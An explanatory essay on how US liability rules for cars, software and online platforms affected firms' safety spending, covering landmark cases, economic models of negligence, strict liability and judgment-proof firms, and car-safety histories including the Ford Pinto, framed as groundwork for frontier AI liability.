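# How liability rules shaped safety spending in cars, software and online platforms, and what carries over to frontier AI

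## The liability rules that cars, software and online platforms started with

Liability law decides who pays when a product or service harms someone, and US law has treated cars, software and online platforms very differently. From the 1960s, people hurt by a badly designed car could sue the company that made it. Software companies wrote licences under which customers gave up most of their claims, and judges enforced those licences. Since 1996, federal law has protected online platforms, which carry posts, listings and videos from their users, against most lawsuits over that material. Many economists and lawyers expect a firm that pays for the harm it causes to spend more on preventing it, and comparing the three industries is one way to test this. People are now having the same argument about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose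 liability the US Congress was debating in late 2026.

### The terms

Most of these rules belong to tort law, which covers wrongs that do not depend on a contract. Under negligence, a firm pays damages only if it took less care than the law requires. A grocer who leaves spilt oil on the floor all afternoon owes damages to a customer who slips on it, but probably would not if staff had checked the aisles every few minutes. Under strict liability, the firm pays however careful it was. If a flaw in the glass makes a lemonade bottle explode in a customer's hand, the bottler owes damages even if it inspected its bottles thoroughly.

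A design defect is a flaw in the plan of a product, so every unit has it. *Automobile Crashworthiness* (Haase, 1975) mentions a vaporiser whose loose-fitting top let hot water escape and scald a person who had knocked it over. An Ohio court ruled for the maker in 1951, partly because the vaporiser was in exactly the condition its maker intended. Judges of that period were reluctant to let juries second-guess engineers, and this reluctance took decades to fade.

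Immunity, or a liability shield, blocks a class of lawsuits regardless of how careful the firm was. *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (Dickinson, 2021) gives the example of Armslist, a classified-advertising website for guns. In 2012 a man under a court order not to possess firearms found a private seller there, bought a pistol, and killed his wife and two other women. The wife's daughter sued the site. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ended the case in 2019 because the site was immune, so no court decided whether it had been careless. An Ohio court had earlier let two police officers sue the promoter of a physical gun show after they were shot with a gun that teenagers had stolen there.

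A safe harbour is protection from liability that lasts only while the firm meets stated conditions. For example, a town might protect shopkeepers from lawsuits over icy pavements only if they clear the snow by nine each morning.

### Cars

In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a carelessly made product could usually sue only the business that had sold it to him. This requirement of a direct contract, called "privity", benefited car makers because they sold to dealers, not drivers. Buick sold a car to a dealer, who sold it to Donald MacPherson. The spokes of one wheel crumbled, the car collapsed, and MacPherson was thrown out and hurt. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and not tested it.

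In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916), writing for New York's highest court, held that Buick still owed MacPherson a duty of care. A maker owes this duty when its product is reasonably certain to endanger life if carelessly made, and when it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. A car with seats for three, built to go fifty miles an hour, plainly met both conditions. Cardozo also tied the amount of checking required to the danger: "The more probable the danger, the greater the need of caution." The standard was still negligence, so Buick would probably have won if it had run ordinary tests on the wheel and missed the flaw.

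The strict liability rule that courts later applied to cars came from a case about a woodworking tool. William Greenman was using a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, when a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. His experts blamed inadequate set screws, and a jury awarded him $65,000. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, Traynor (1963) upheld the award for the Supreme Court of California and announced a general rule. A manufacturer that markets an article, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, is strictly liable if a defect in it injures someone. Traynor said the purpose was to move the cost of injuries from people "powerless to protect themselves" to the manufacturer, which is a reason about who should bear a loss. On prevention, he could draw on his own 1944 opinion about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, which argued for placing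 responsibility wherever it would most effectively reduce the hazard. In 1964 the court applied the rule to a car in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.*, and Ford could not escape liability by pointing to the dealers who had handled the car after it left the factory.

None of this settled what a car maker owes to people in a crash that the car did not cause. Roy Evans died when another vehicle hit the side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon, whose X-shaped frame had no steel rails along the sides. His widow argued that side rails would have protected him better. Knoch (1966), in *Evans v. General Motors Corporation*, rejected the claim for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Indiana. He wrote that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose, even if the maker could foresee them. He added that General Motors could also foresee people driving into lakes, but nobody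 expected it to fit pontoons. If the country wanted cars that were safe to crash in, he wrote, Congress could require them. Judge Kiley dissented, citing more than 45,000 road deaths a year and noting that General Motors had advertised the protection side rails gave in its 1959 Oldsmobile.

Two years later another federal appeals court went the other way. Erling Larsen had been driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision drove the steering shaft back into his head. General Motors argued that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer to occupy during an impact. Gibson (1968), in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, called the company's view of a car's intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic", and cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone. Makers therefore had to take reasonable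 care to limit injuries in a crash, though they did not have to build an accident-proof car. They owed damages only for the extra harm caused by the bad design.

Courts split between the two decisions for years. Haase imagined five buyers, each hurt by a different design choice, and pointed out that whether they could sue depended on where the case was heard. The Seventh Circuit overruled *Evans* in *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977), but in 1981 two federal appeals courts still disagreed about whether North Carolina law allowed such claims.

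*Resolution of "Crashworthiness" Design Claims* (Hoenig, 1981) argues that the *Larsen* duty is too vague to guide an engineer. A company told to minimise injuries still has to choose a speed to design for, and if it picks 30 miles an hour, an expert witness can always testify that it should have picked 35 or 50. The company learns whether its choice was adequate from a jury, years after the design is fixed. Defenders of the rule, whom Haase cites, reply that juries already judge the care taken by experts in other fields. The dispute matters for safety spending because a firm can only respond to a rule if it can predict what the rule requires.

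### Software

Contracts originally set software companies' liability. A program usually comes with a licence that disclaims responsibility for defects or caps what the vendor will pay, often at the price of the program. Chong (2013) writes in *Bad Code* that, with no statute preventing it, courts have interpreted these licences to let vendors disclaim almost all liability for defects.

The leading case on whether such licences are binding, *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), concerned copying rather than a defect. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a telephone directory on CD-ROM, and its licence allowed only non-commercial copying. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the data over the internet. He argued that terms sealed inside a box could not be part of the contract, and the trial judge agreed. The Seventh Circuit reversed, holding "shrinkwrap" licences enforceable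 unless their terms are objectionable on grounds that apply to contracts in general. The same reasoning applies to disclaimers of liability. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court enforced a liability cap against a building contractor that blamed faulty bidding software for a bid about $1.95 million too low.

Car makers had also tried to exclude liability by contract. One of Traynor's grounds for placing strict liability in tort was that courts had refused to let manufacturers define the scope of their own responsibility for defective products. The difference lies mostly in the kind of harm, because US contract law makes it hard to exclude liability for injuries from consumer goods and much easier to exclude liability for commercial losses.

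The economic loss rule usually stops a customer from avoiding the licence by suing in tort. Under this rule, someone who has lost only money, with no bodily injury or damage to other property, must generally seek compensation under a contract. Most software failures cause this kind of loss, such as lost sales, a stolen customer list or the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion. The customer is then left with a contract under which the vendor does not pay. People with no contract, such as a shop's customers whose card numbers were stolen, are in an even worse position. The rule has exceptions that vary from state to state, and it does not protect the maker of a car or medical device whose faulty software injures somebody.

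### Online platforms

The first courts to consider online services borrowed from the law of print. A newspaper is liable for a libel it prints, while a bookshop or newsstand is ordinarily liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, of the libel in what it sold. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated CompuServe, an early online service, like a newsstand. It held that CompuServe was not liable for the contents of a newsletter it carried, because it did not review the newsletter before subscribers could read it.

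Prodigy, a competitor, presented itself as a family service and screened its message boards. After an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, a New York trial court ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that Prodigy was a publisher of every post because it screened some of them. Together, the two cases discouraged safety work, because a service was legally safer if it did no screening at all.

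Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under one of its two main provisions, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The other protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. According to Goldman's *The United States' Approach to "Platform" Regulation*, services are not liable for third-party content or for their decisions about filtering it. They do not have to register, warn anyone or moderate anything to qualify for this protection.

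It was unclear at first whether Section 230 preserved the older rule that a bookseller can be liable for continuing to sell a book after learning that it is libellous. An anonymous user of America Online posted Kenneth Zeran's telephone number on advertisements for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing, and Zeran complained that the company was slow to take the posts down. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim even though the company had notice. Section 230 removed the penalty for screening, but as the courts read it, a platform that fails to screen or ignores complaints is protected too.

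The shield has gaps. It does not cover federal criminal prosecutions or, since 2018, certain claims about sex trafficking. Nor does it cover federal copyright claims, for which Congress wrote a separate safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A service that hosts users' files keeps that protection only if it:

- names an agent to receive complaints from copyright owners;
- removes material promptly after a valid notice, or once it otherwise learns of the infringement;
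- takes no direct financial benefit from infringement that it has the right and ability to control;
- adopts and reasonably carries out a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

An online platform has no general duty to search for infringing files. The same company may be under some time pressure to remove a pirated song but not a libel.

### Why safety spending is hard to see

To find out whether these rules changed behaviour, a researcher needs to know what firms spent on safety, which they seldom report. Company accounts may give a total for research and development but rarely a separate figure for safety. Often the company itself could not work out the figure, because the same spending also serves other purposes. A stiffer car body, for example, improves handling as well as protection in a crash. In software, Chong quotes James Whittaker, a former Google engineering director,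 who says quality comes from mixing development and testing until nobody can tell them apart. Firms also have a legal reason to keep such figures private, because plaintiffs could use a memo that compares the cost of a safer part with the injuries it would prevent.

Studies therefore rely on stand-ins.

| Stand-in | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Total research and development in company accounts | How much went on safety and how much on speed, style or new features |
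| Patents | Inventions, which a researcher can sort by technical field | Testing and inspection, which firms rarely patent; inventions that never reach a product |
| Product launches | New models or products per year | Whether a firm held back a dangerous product or a useful one |
| Patch times | Days from the report of a software flaw to the vendor's fix | Care taken before release; whether users install the fix |
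| Moderation staff | People employed to review users' posts | Their accuracy, the work done by software, and changes to the product itself |
| Accident rates | Deaths or injuries per mile driven or hour flown | The effect of drivers, roads, medical care and regulation |

Simple counts also ignore how much exposure each vulnerability creates. Chong cites scans by the security company Qualys in which a tenth of vulnerabilities accounted for 90 per cent of exposure, so a vendor could fix most of its flaws and still leave most of the exposure.

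Accident rates come closest to what the public cares about, but they can be misleading about who is safer. Hoenig describes a Columbia University study of experimental safety cars built in the 1970s. The lightest American prototype weighed 4,900 pounds, while the average car on the road at the time weighed about 3,000. The prototypes would have protected their occupants, but the study concluded that introducing them would raise the national death toll for several years because of the damage they would do to other cars.

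Missing precautions are even harder to detect when failures are rare. According to the dissent in *MacPherson*, the wheel's manufacturer had supplied Buick with eighty thousand wheels, and none had proved to be made of defective wood before the accident in that case. A researcher could not have told from the earlier accident record that Buick was not testing its wheels.

The timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of liability on car safety. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, between *Evans* and *Larsen*, which gave a federal agency the power to set safety standards for every new car. Car design changed after *Larsen*, but the courts, the agency, or buyers who had started to ask about seat belts could explain a drop in deaths per mile in the 1970s.

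## What economic models predict about liability and safety investment

Safety spending is hard to observe, so anyone looking for the effect of a liability rule needs to know in advance what effect to expect. Economists have modeled these effects since the 1970s. In most of these models, a firm compares the price of a precaution with the money the precaution would save it, and the liability rule changes how much the firm saves.

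### The basic result

Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, gives the standard version. A firm spends s dollars on the safety of each unit it sells. The unit has a probability r(s) of injuring its buyer, and an injury costs L dollars. Spending more lowers the risk, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. If the firm pays for every injury, safety and accidents together cost it

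s + r(s)L

per unit. This sum is smallest at the level of spending s* where

−r′(s*)L = 1.

The left side is the expected harm (its probability times its size) that one more dollar of safety spending would prevent. The firm therefore keeps spending until the last dollar reduces the harm it expects to pay for by exactly one dollar. Some accidents still happen at s*, because preventing them would cost more than the accidents themselves.

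The same reasoning works for a single precaution. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost $100m, and a $3m precaution would cut the chance to 4%. Expected harm would fall by $6m, from $10m to $4m, so society gains if the firm buys the precaution. But the firm counts only its own losses. Since the precaution lowers the chance of an accident by six percentage points, it pays for itself only if an accident would cost the firm more than $50m (6% of $50m is $3m).

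Under strict liability, a firm that can pay in full would lose the whole $100m in an accident. The precaution saves it $6m, so the firm buys it. Under immunity the firm pays no damages, but it may lose customers after an accident. If that costs it a fifth of the harm, or $20m, the precaution saves it only $1.2m and the firm does without. It would still pay up to $1.2m for the same reduction in risk. The model predicts that immune firms will take cheap precautions and skip expensive ones.

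### Firms that cannot pay

A firm cannot lose more than it owns. If it could not pay the full damages for the harm it might cause, it is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how this affects the firm's incentives. Suppose the firm in the example has only $40m. An accident would bankrupt it, and it would lose $40m whether its victims had lost $40m or $100m. Under strict liability, the precaution saves it 6% of $40m, or $2.4m, so the firm does not buy it at the $3m price.

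Negligence gives the same firm a stronger reason to take care. Under strict liability, a careful firm still pays for any accident that happens, so a precaution that cuts the chance of a $40m accident from 10% to 4% lowers its expected bill from $4m to $1.6m. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing even if the accident happens, so the precaution removes the whole expected bill and the firm buys it.

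| Firm's assets | What the $3m precaution saves under strict liability | What it saves under accurate negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $20m | $1.2m (firm skips it) | $2m (firm skips it) |
| $40m | $2.4m (firm skips it) | $4m (firm buys it) |
| $60m | $3.6m (firm buys it) | $6m (firm buys it) |
| $100m | $6m (firm buys it) | $10m (firm buys it) |

Shavell proved a general version of this pattern. A firm with very few assets takes too little care under either rule. Negligence produces the right level of care at a lower level of assets than strict liability does, even if the firm could not pay for the whole accident. In the example, a firm needs $30m in assets to take the right level of care under negligence and $50m under strict liability.

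The comparison depends partly on whether care costs money. Shavell assumed that care takes effort but does not use up the firm's assets. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, assumed that it costs money and found the opposite result, that firms take more care under strict liability. A firm close to insolvency pays for precautions partly with money that would otherwise go to its victims, which makes the precautions cheaper for the firm. The effect is small in the worked example. If the $3m for precautions comes out of the firm's assets, strict liability starts to work when the firm has $48m in assets instead of $50m, still well above the $30m that negligence requires.

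Firms also avoid some liability when victims do not sue or cannot prove what hurt them. If only 40% of victims recover their losses, a firm of any size expects to pay $40m for a $100m accident. As with the firm that has only $40m, strict liability then gives too little incentive for safety, while accurate negligence gives enough. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists had treated missing lawsuits and insufficient assets as one problem, and they argue for separating them. After a $30m accident, for example, the firm with $40m pays in full, but a firm expects to pay only $12m if 40% of its victims recover. A court can make up for missing claims by multiplying damages by 2.5, but no multiplier will get more than $40m out of a firm that has $40m.

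Negligence has its own weakness, because a careful firm does not pay for the harm that remains and may keep selling a product that society would be better off without. Suppose a product earns $5m before counting a $3m precaution and $4m in remaining expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm that could pay in full would withdraw the product, because these costs total $7m. Under negligence, the firm spends $3m on the precaution, leaves the other $4m with the victims and keeps selling. Insolvency can cause the same problem under strict liability. Shavell imagines an electric company worth $100m that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the company itself can lose no more than $100m.

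Liability insurance could close the gap, but a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it. For the firm with $40m, full cover at a fair price would cost $10m, and 60% of that would pay for losses it could otherwise leave with its victims. If the law makes insurance compulsory, the effect on safety in Shavell's model depends on whether the insurer can check for the precaution. An insurer that can check charges $10m without the precaution and $4m with it, so the firm buys the precaution. An insurer that cannot check charges the same either way, so the firm takes no care. Compulsory insurance can then reduce safety, because a firm with $60m would have bought the precaution to protect its own assets but has no reason to once it is fully insured.

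Geistfeld cites a 1977 US government study that found insurers rarely based premiums on how dangerous a manufacturer's products were. Insurers later did so more often, and firms also began to carry more of the risk themselves. By one estimate, the share of liability costs that firms paid directly rose from 4.9% in 1970 to 51.7% in 1979.

Shavell also considers requiring anyone entering a risky business to have a minimum level of assets. However, this would exclude firms able to pay the $4m of expected harm but not the $100m of actual harm. Another option is to make shareholders or a parent company liable, which improves safety if they have money at stake and can control what the firm does.

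### Buyers who already know the risk

The immunity example assumed that customers' reactions cost the firm a fifth of the harm, and the case for product liability depends heavily on that fraction. Buyers who knew the exact risk would count their expected injuries as part of the price. Together, they would pay up to $6m more for the version with the precaution, so even an immune firm would add it. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a $25 chainsaw guard that prevents $100 of accident losses. Informed buyers will pay $25 more for the guard, so the manufacturer fits it without the threat of a lawsuit.

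Polinsky and Shavell accept that real buyers know less than this, but argue that buyers of widely sold products often know enough, because journalists and regulators watch those products closely. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Audi's US sales fell 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. A US study later blamed the drivers, which shows how inaccurate such reactions can be.

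Regulators add a further incentive, so liability adds only the safety that buyers and regulators have not already secured. Car makers, for instance, were fitting many models with electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, before regulators required it. Polinsky and Shavell weigh this limited benefit against the cost of lawsuits, which is more than a dollar in legal expenses for every dollar victims receive. They conclude that the case for product liability is weak for many widely sold products.

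They find the case stronger for obscure products, such as a space heater from a small local manufacturer. It is also stronger for harm to third parties. Fishermen who lose their catch to an oil spill, for example, cannot take their business elsewhere because they were never the oil company's customers. Buyers also react weakly when injuries are rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to a product. In Geistfeld's example, a flaw doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and a buyer could use the product for years without noticing. Even a buyer who knows the risk may ignore it if a health insurer will pay the medical bills, because insurers do not usually charge more to people who buy dangerous products.

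In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that Polinsky and Shavell judge lawsuits much more harshly than market pressure and regulation. Buyers react late: defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Regulators have small budgets, depend on companies for information and face political pressure. Lawsuits can also uncover dangers that journalists then report and regulators investigate, so removing liability might weaken both market pressure and regulation. Goldberg and Zipursky also question why, if courts and regulators really do the same job, the courts should be the ones to stop.

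Polinsky and Shavell answered their critics in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010). They say they did not propose ending liability for all widely sold products, and that whether liability is justified depends on the product. They accept that lawsuits can reveal dangers, but doubt that this matters much for popular products, whose problems usually come to light anyway. They object that their critics cite no study in which liability reduced accident rates and never weigh the legal costs.

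Much of this dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Goldberg and Zipursky think it unreasonable to abolish a body of law because a handful of rough studies failed to detect its effect. Polinsky and Shavell think a system this expensive needs evidence in its favour. Theory cannot settle this, because it shows only that liability adds less where buyers and regulators are already effective. Estimating how much less requires data on particular industries.

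### Courts that make mistakes

The advantage of negligence in the worked example depends on courts telling careful firms from careless ones. The firm with $40m faces an expected bill of $4m for carelessness only if courts always recognise it. If courts miss more than a quarter of careless firms, the expected bill drops below $3m and the firm skips the precaution. Courts may also blame careful firms by mistake, in which case taking care no longer removes the whole bill. If courts could not tell the difference at all, negligence would give the same incentive as a strict liability rule under which fewer claims succeed.

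Such mistakes are likely in design cases, where the plaintiff must show that the whole product should have been designed differently. Geistfeld adds that victims who cannot tell whether a design was reasonable may never sue, so some manufacturers will choose to be negligent. Mistakes can also lead firms to overspend on safety to avoid being sued. Hoenig raises a similar problem in complaining that a car maker cannot know which crash speed a jury will expect it to design for. Strict liability avoids part of the problem because the court does not have to decide how careful the firm was.

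Courts may find new products especially hard to judge. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that if courts are biased against unfamiliar risks, liability will discourage new products, including safer ones. Suppose a firm's old product has a 10% chance of causing the $100m accident and a new replacement has a 5% chance. If courts always award damages for accidents involving the new product but only 40% of the time for the old one, the new product costs the firm $5m in expected damages and the old one $4m, so the firm keeps the more dangerous product.

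Even without biased courts, liability can change how much firms innovate. Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Product Liability, Multidimensional R&D and Innovation*, model a firm that chooses how safe and how novel to make its product. More liability always makes the product safer. A safer product sells better, which raises the return on making it more novel. But safety work can also make novelty more expensive, for example if engineers have to test every new feature. If this effect is large enough, the firm makes a safer but less novel product, and consumers can end up worse off. If the two kinds of research do not affect each other's cost, novelty rises because demand rises. An earlier model by Viscusi and Moore had predicted no effect on novelty in that case. Their statistical work found that research spending first rises and then falls as liability costs grow.

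### Regulation as an alternative

A regulator can avoid several of these problems by ordering the firm to take the precaution. The order works whether the firm has $40m or $400m, and whether or not its victims would sue. Lam (2016), in *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, notes that Shavell's 1984 comparison of liability with safety standards rests on two weaknesses of liability, that firms may go bankrupt and that victims may not sue.

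However, the regulator has to know that the precaution exists and is worth its price. A firm facing liability has a reason to work this out, and it usually knows its product better than the regulator does. Standards therefore suit precautions that an outsider can identify and check, while liability is more useful when only the firm can tell which precautions are needed. A firm that complies with a standard also pays nothing for the $4m of expected harm that remains, so, as under negligence, it may sell products that are not worth their risk.

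### Users who share control, and repairs after sale

Victims can often reduce the risk too, as drivers do by wearing seat belts and software users do by installing updates. If a firm pays for all harm whatever its users do, the users may become careless, at least where money can make up for the loss. Lam describes the classic solution, from a 1973 model by Brown, in which the firm is strictly liable except to victims who were careless themselves. The firm takes care because it expects to pay, and victims take care to keep their right to compensation.

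This solution can fail when the firm can choose between preventing a problem before sale and repairing it afterwards. Chen and Hua (2012), cited by Lin and Zhang, studied how liability affects both choices. In the worked example, suppose that six out of ten accidents give enough warning for a repair, which costs $30m. A potential accident now costs the firm $58m on average instead of $100m. The precaution saves 6% of that, about $3.5m, and is still worth buying. But if users bear the cost of the repair, through the hours they spend installing it, the firm pays only for accidents that come without warning, and a potential accident costs it $40m on average. The precaution then saves the firm only $2.4m, so it prefers to ship the product without the precaution and repair it later, even though it is liable for every accident that happens.

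In Lam's model, a software provider divides its spending between preventing attacks and limiting damage by finding bugs before hackers do. When it finds a bug, it tells its users, and some of them take the time and effort to patch. Full liability in this model covers everything users lose in an attack but not the burden of patching, for which providers rarely have to compensate them. The provider therefore takes the benefit of patching into account but not the burden on users, so it spends too much on finding bugs. Because finding bugs is a substitute for preventing attacks, it also spends too little on prevention.

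Lam's remedy combines regulation with partial liability. A regulator sets a minimum standard for attack prevention, which it can enforce by testing products against known vulnerabilities. The regulator cannot easily check how hard a provider looks for unknown bugs, so liability has to provide the incentive for that work. The provider should pay only part of its users' losses, and the right share depends on how much patching costs compared with the losses it avoids. If patching saves a user $10 in expected losses, and the users who patch spend $5 on it on average, the provider should pay half of users' losses.

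The problem disappears if patching costs users nothing, which is nearly the case with automatic updates. In an earlier version of the paper, *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, Lam (2015) adds that full liability would also be efficient if it covered users' patching costs.

Lam's model has a monopolist provider and no prices, so it doesn't capture the pressure from buyers that Polinsky and Shavell rely on. It also assumes that the regulator knows the right standard. More generally, it shows that making one party pay for all the damage can distort the kind of safety work that party does, which also matters in models of AI developers and the firms that build on them.

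### Predictions to test

| Prediction | Evidence that would count against it | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that start to face liability add precautions they had thought too expensive | Designs change only when regulators or buyers demand it | Cars: design histories and what engineers and managers reported |
| Liability adds little safety where buyers know the risk and regulators are active | Accident rates in such industries fall as liability costs rise | Statistical studies of liability costs, research and product safety |
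| Liability encourages safety research, but can hold back new products | Firms under heavy liability launch as many new products as other firms | Statistical studies of liability costs, research and product safety |
| Cutting off liability makes products less safe, unless buyers or regulators fill the gap | Safety holds up even where buyers cannot judge the risk and regulators do little | Small aircraft: what happened when makers' liability was cut off in 1994 |
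| Immune firms take cheap precautions and those their customers notice, and neglect harm to outsiders | Immune firms spend heavily on preventing harm that costs them no business | Platforms under immunity: the record since 1996 |
| Cutting back immunity leads firms to take more precautions and to close some services | Firms change neither their precautions nor their services | Platforms where immunity was cut back: statutes, foreign law and design lawsuits |
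| Firms that bear the loss invest more in preventing it, and firms that do not bear it leave more repairs until after sale | Vendors that disclaim liability protect users as well as firms that cannot | Software security: vendors that disclaimed liability and banks that could not |
| Strict liability has a weak effect on firms that could cause far more harm than they can pay for | Such firms take as much care as firms that can pay in full | Which findings carry over to frontier AI developers |

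## Cars: design histories and what engineers and managers reported

From 1968, more and more American courts accepted that a car maker could owe damages for injuries that its design had made worse in a crash. The models predict that companies in this position will add precautions they had thought too expensive. Design histories, surveys and interviews offer some evidence on whether they did. Design histories follow one part of a car, such as a door latch, from the first warnings to the redesign. They can show that a company knew of a fix, what it would have cost and what happened just before the company adopted it. They cannot show whether the company would have adopted it without the threat of liability, and they tend to cover parts that people sued over. In surveys and interviews, managers and engineers give their reasons, but they have a stake in the debate over lawsuits.

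### What changed after crash-protection suits

New York's highest court accepted crash-protection suits in 1973 and Maryland's in 1974, according to Haase. When states adopt a rule at different times, researchers can usually compare those that have it with those that do not. That comparison is of little use here, because a company sells the same car in every state. Once a few large states allow the suits, it has to reconsider the design for all of them.

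The most detailed argument that lawsuits made cars safer comes from plaintiffs' lawyers. *Driven to Safety* (2010) covers eleven features, from fuel tanks to seat backs, and credits lawsuits with improving most of them. FindLaw's *Can Trial Lawyers Really Help Make Cars Safer?* lists two dozen cases, and in some of them gives regulators or publicity part of the credit.

It is hard to check how much credit lawsuits deserve for safer door latches. General Motors made about 30 million cars between 1978 and 1987 with a latch known as Type III, and its own engineers recommended a recall. *Driven to Safety* reports that the company balked at the cost of nearly $1bn, about $33 a car, and settled claims secretly until a jury awarded $150m in 1996. FindLaw says that a 1996 verdict contributed significantly to improvements in the latch, but General Motors had stopped making those cars nine years earlier.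 The two accounts disagree about which lawsuits led to recessed door handles, which make doors less likely to open in a crash. FindLaw credits suits from the mid-1960s, and *Driven to Safety* credits suits over injuries such as one in 2001. A federal standard for door locks took effect in 1968.

The evidence that liability made cars safer is weaker still for roofs. Suits over collapsing roofs began in 1969, and FindLaw calls them a substantial factor in making roofs stronger. Yet *Driven to Safety* reports that five of six General Motors models failed the company's own roof tests around 1971, and that manufacturers then opposed tougher federal standards for three decades. In 1997 the roof of a Chevrolet Blazer collapsed more than eight inches in a rollover, paralysing Penny Shipler, who won $18.6m in 2006. By this account, almost thirty years of lawsuits had not led manufacturers to build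 strong roofs. The stronger federal rule was due to take effect in 2012.

Children sometimes leaned on a rocker switch and closed a power window on themselves. Rules abroad had led European and Asian car makers to use a switch that must be pulled up to close the window. *Driven to Safety* says that many American manufacturers fitted this safer switch to cars they sold abroad but kept the rocker switch at home, where no federal rule covered it. They did the same with three-point rear seat belts, saving $12 a car. American buyers could sue and foreign buyers mostly did not, so in these two cases regulation did more than the threat of a lawsuit to get safer equipment into cars.

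The best example of lawsuits making a car safer involves a Ford transmission that could seem to be in "park" when it was not, so that a slammed door could jolt the car into reverse. An internal memo showed that Ford's engineers had known of the problem since 1971. According to both accounts, Ford removed the hazard only after losing two lawsuits, which FindLaw dates to 1979. Federal investigators also looked into the problem, but in 1980 they settled for having Ford mail warning stickers to owners.

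A federal mandate eventually put air bags in most cars, after buyers' interest had not been enough to do so. General Motors found in 1971 that between 40% and 50% of customers would pay extra for air bags, and it sold them as an option in the mid-1970s. By 1988 only 2% of new cars had them. *Driven to Safety* credits more than 100 lawsuits with changing this, but a federal rule had already begun to phase in automatic crash protection with 1987 models, and in 1991 Congress required air bags in all new cars. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the federal rule blocked suits over a missing air bag in a 1987 Honda.

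Two essays in *The Liability Maze*, a 1991 Brookings Institution book, try to weigh these causes without a client to defend. John Graham, a risk analyst, studied several redesigns of models already on the road, but not how engineers design new ones. *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (Schwartz, 1994) summarises Graham's finding that lawsuits were often a contributing factor, and that verdicts sometimes led a manufacturer to make a change immediately that it would otherwise have made later for market reasons. Graham also analysed 38 years of traffic deaths and could not find that product liability had been a major benefit. Murray Mackay, a British crash researcher, was more sceptical, arguing that lawsuits had done little for crash protection and had discouraged new designs.

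This record fits the argument of Schwartz, a law professor, that liability makes firms take some extra care, but less than the models predict. The effect should be stronger for large car makers than for most firms, because companies such as Ford carry much of their own liability instead of insuring it.

The size of the effect cannot be determined from the overall death rate. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 21.65 in 1923 to 1.33 in 2008, but the decline began decades before anyone could sue over crash protection. The Cato Institute article on product liability finds no apparent connection between accident trends and surges in liability costs.

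### The Ford Pinto

The Pinto, a small car that Ford began selling in 1970, is the example people cite most often. In the popular version, Ford knew the fuel tank could explode, calculated that paying for burn deaths was cheaper than an $11 repair, and changed its behavior after a jury made it pay $125m. The legend began with Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), which said that Ford waited eight years to improve the tank because a cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life showed that earlier changes were not worth the cost.

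The calculation is real, but it was not about the Pinto's tank. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces it:

| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 × $200,000 | $36.0m |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 × $67,000 | $12.1m |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 × $700 | $1.5m |
| Total benefit | | $49.5m |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million cars and light trucks × $11 | $137m |

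The heading shows that the analysis concerned a federal rollover test, while the Pinto's problem was rear-end collisions. The analysis covered 12.5 million vehicles, but only a little over two million Pintos were on the road. Schwartz corrected the story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Ford had written the analysis for the federal safety regulator, which supplied the $200,000 value per life, and the judge in the best-known Pinto case did not let the jury see the document. The change would have been worth making at about $690,000 per life, with the other figures unchanged.

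The case against Ford does not depend on that memo. In May 1972 Lilly Gray's new Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles an hour. Gray died of burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981), a California appeals court opinion, describes the car's design. Ford wanted the car to weigh at most 2,000 pounds and cost at most $2,000. Styling came before engineering, and the tank went behind the rear axle with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash. In Ford's own tests at 21 miles an hour, exposed parts of the axle housing punctured the tank.

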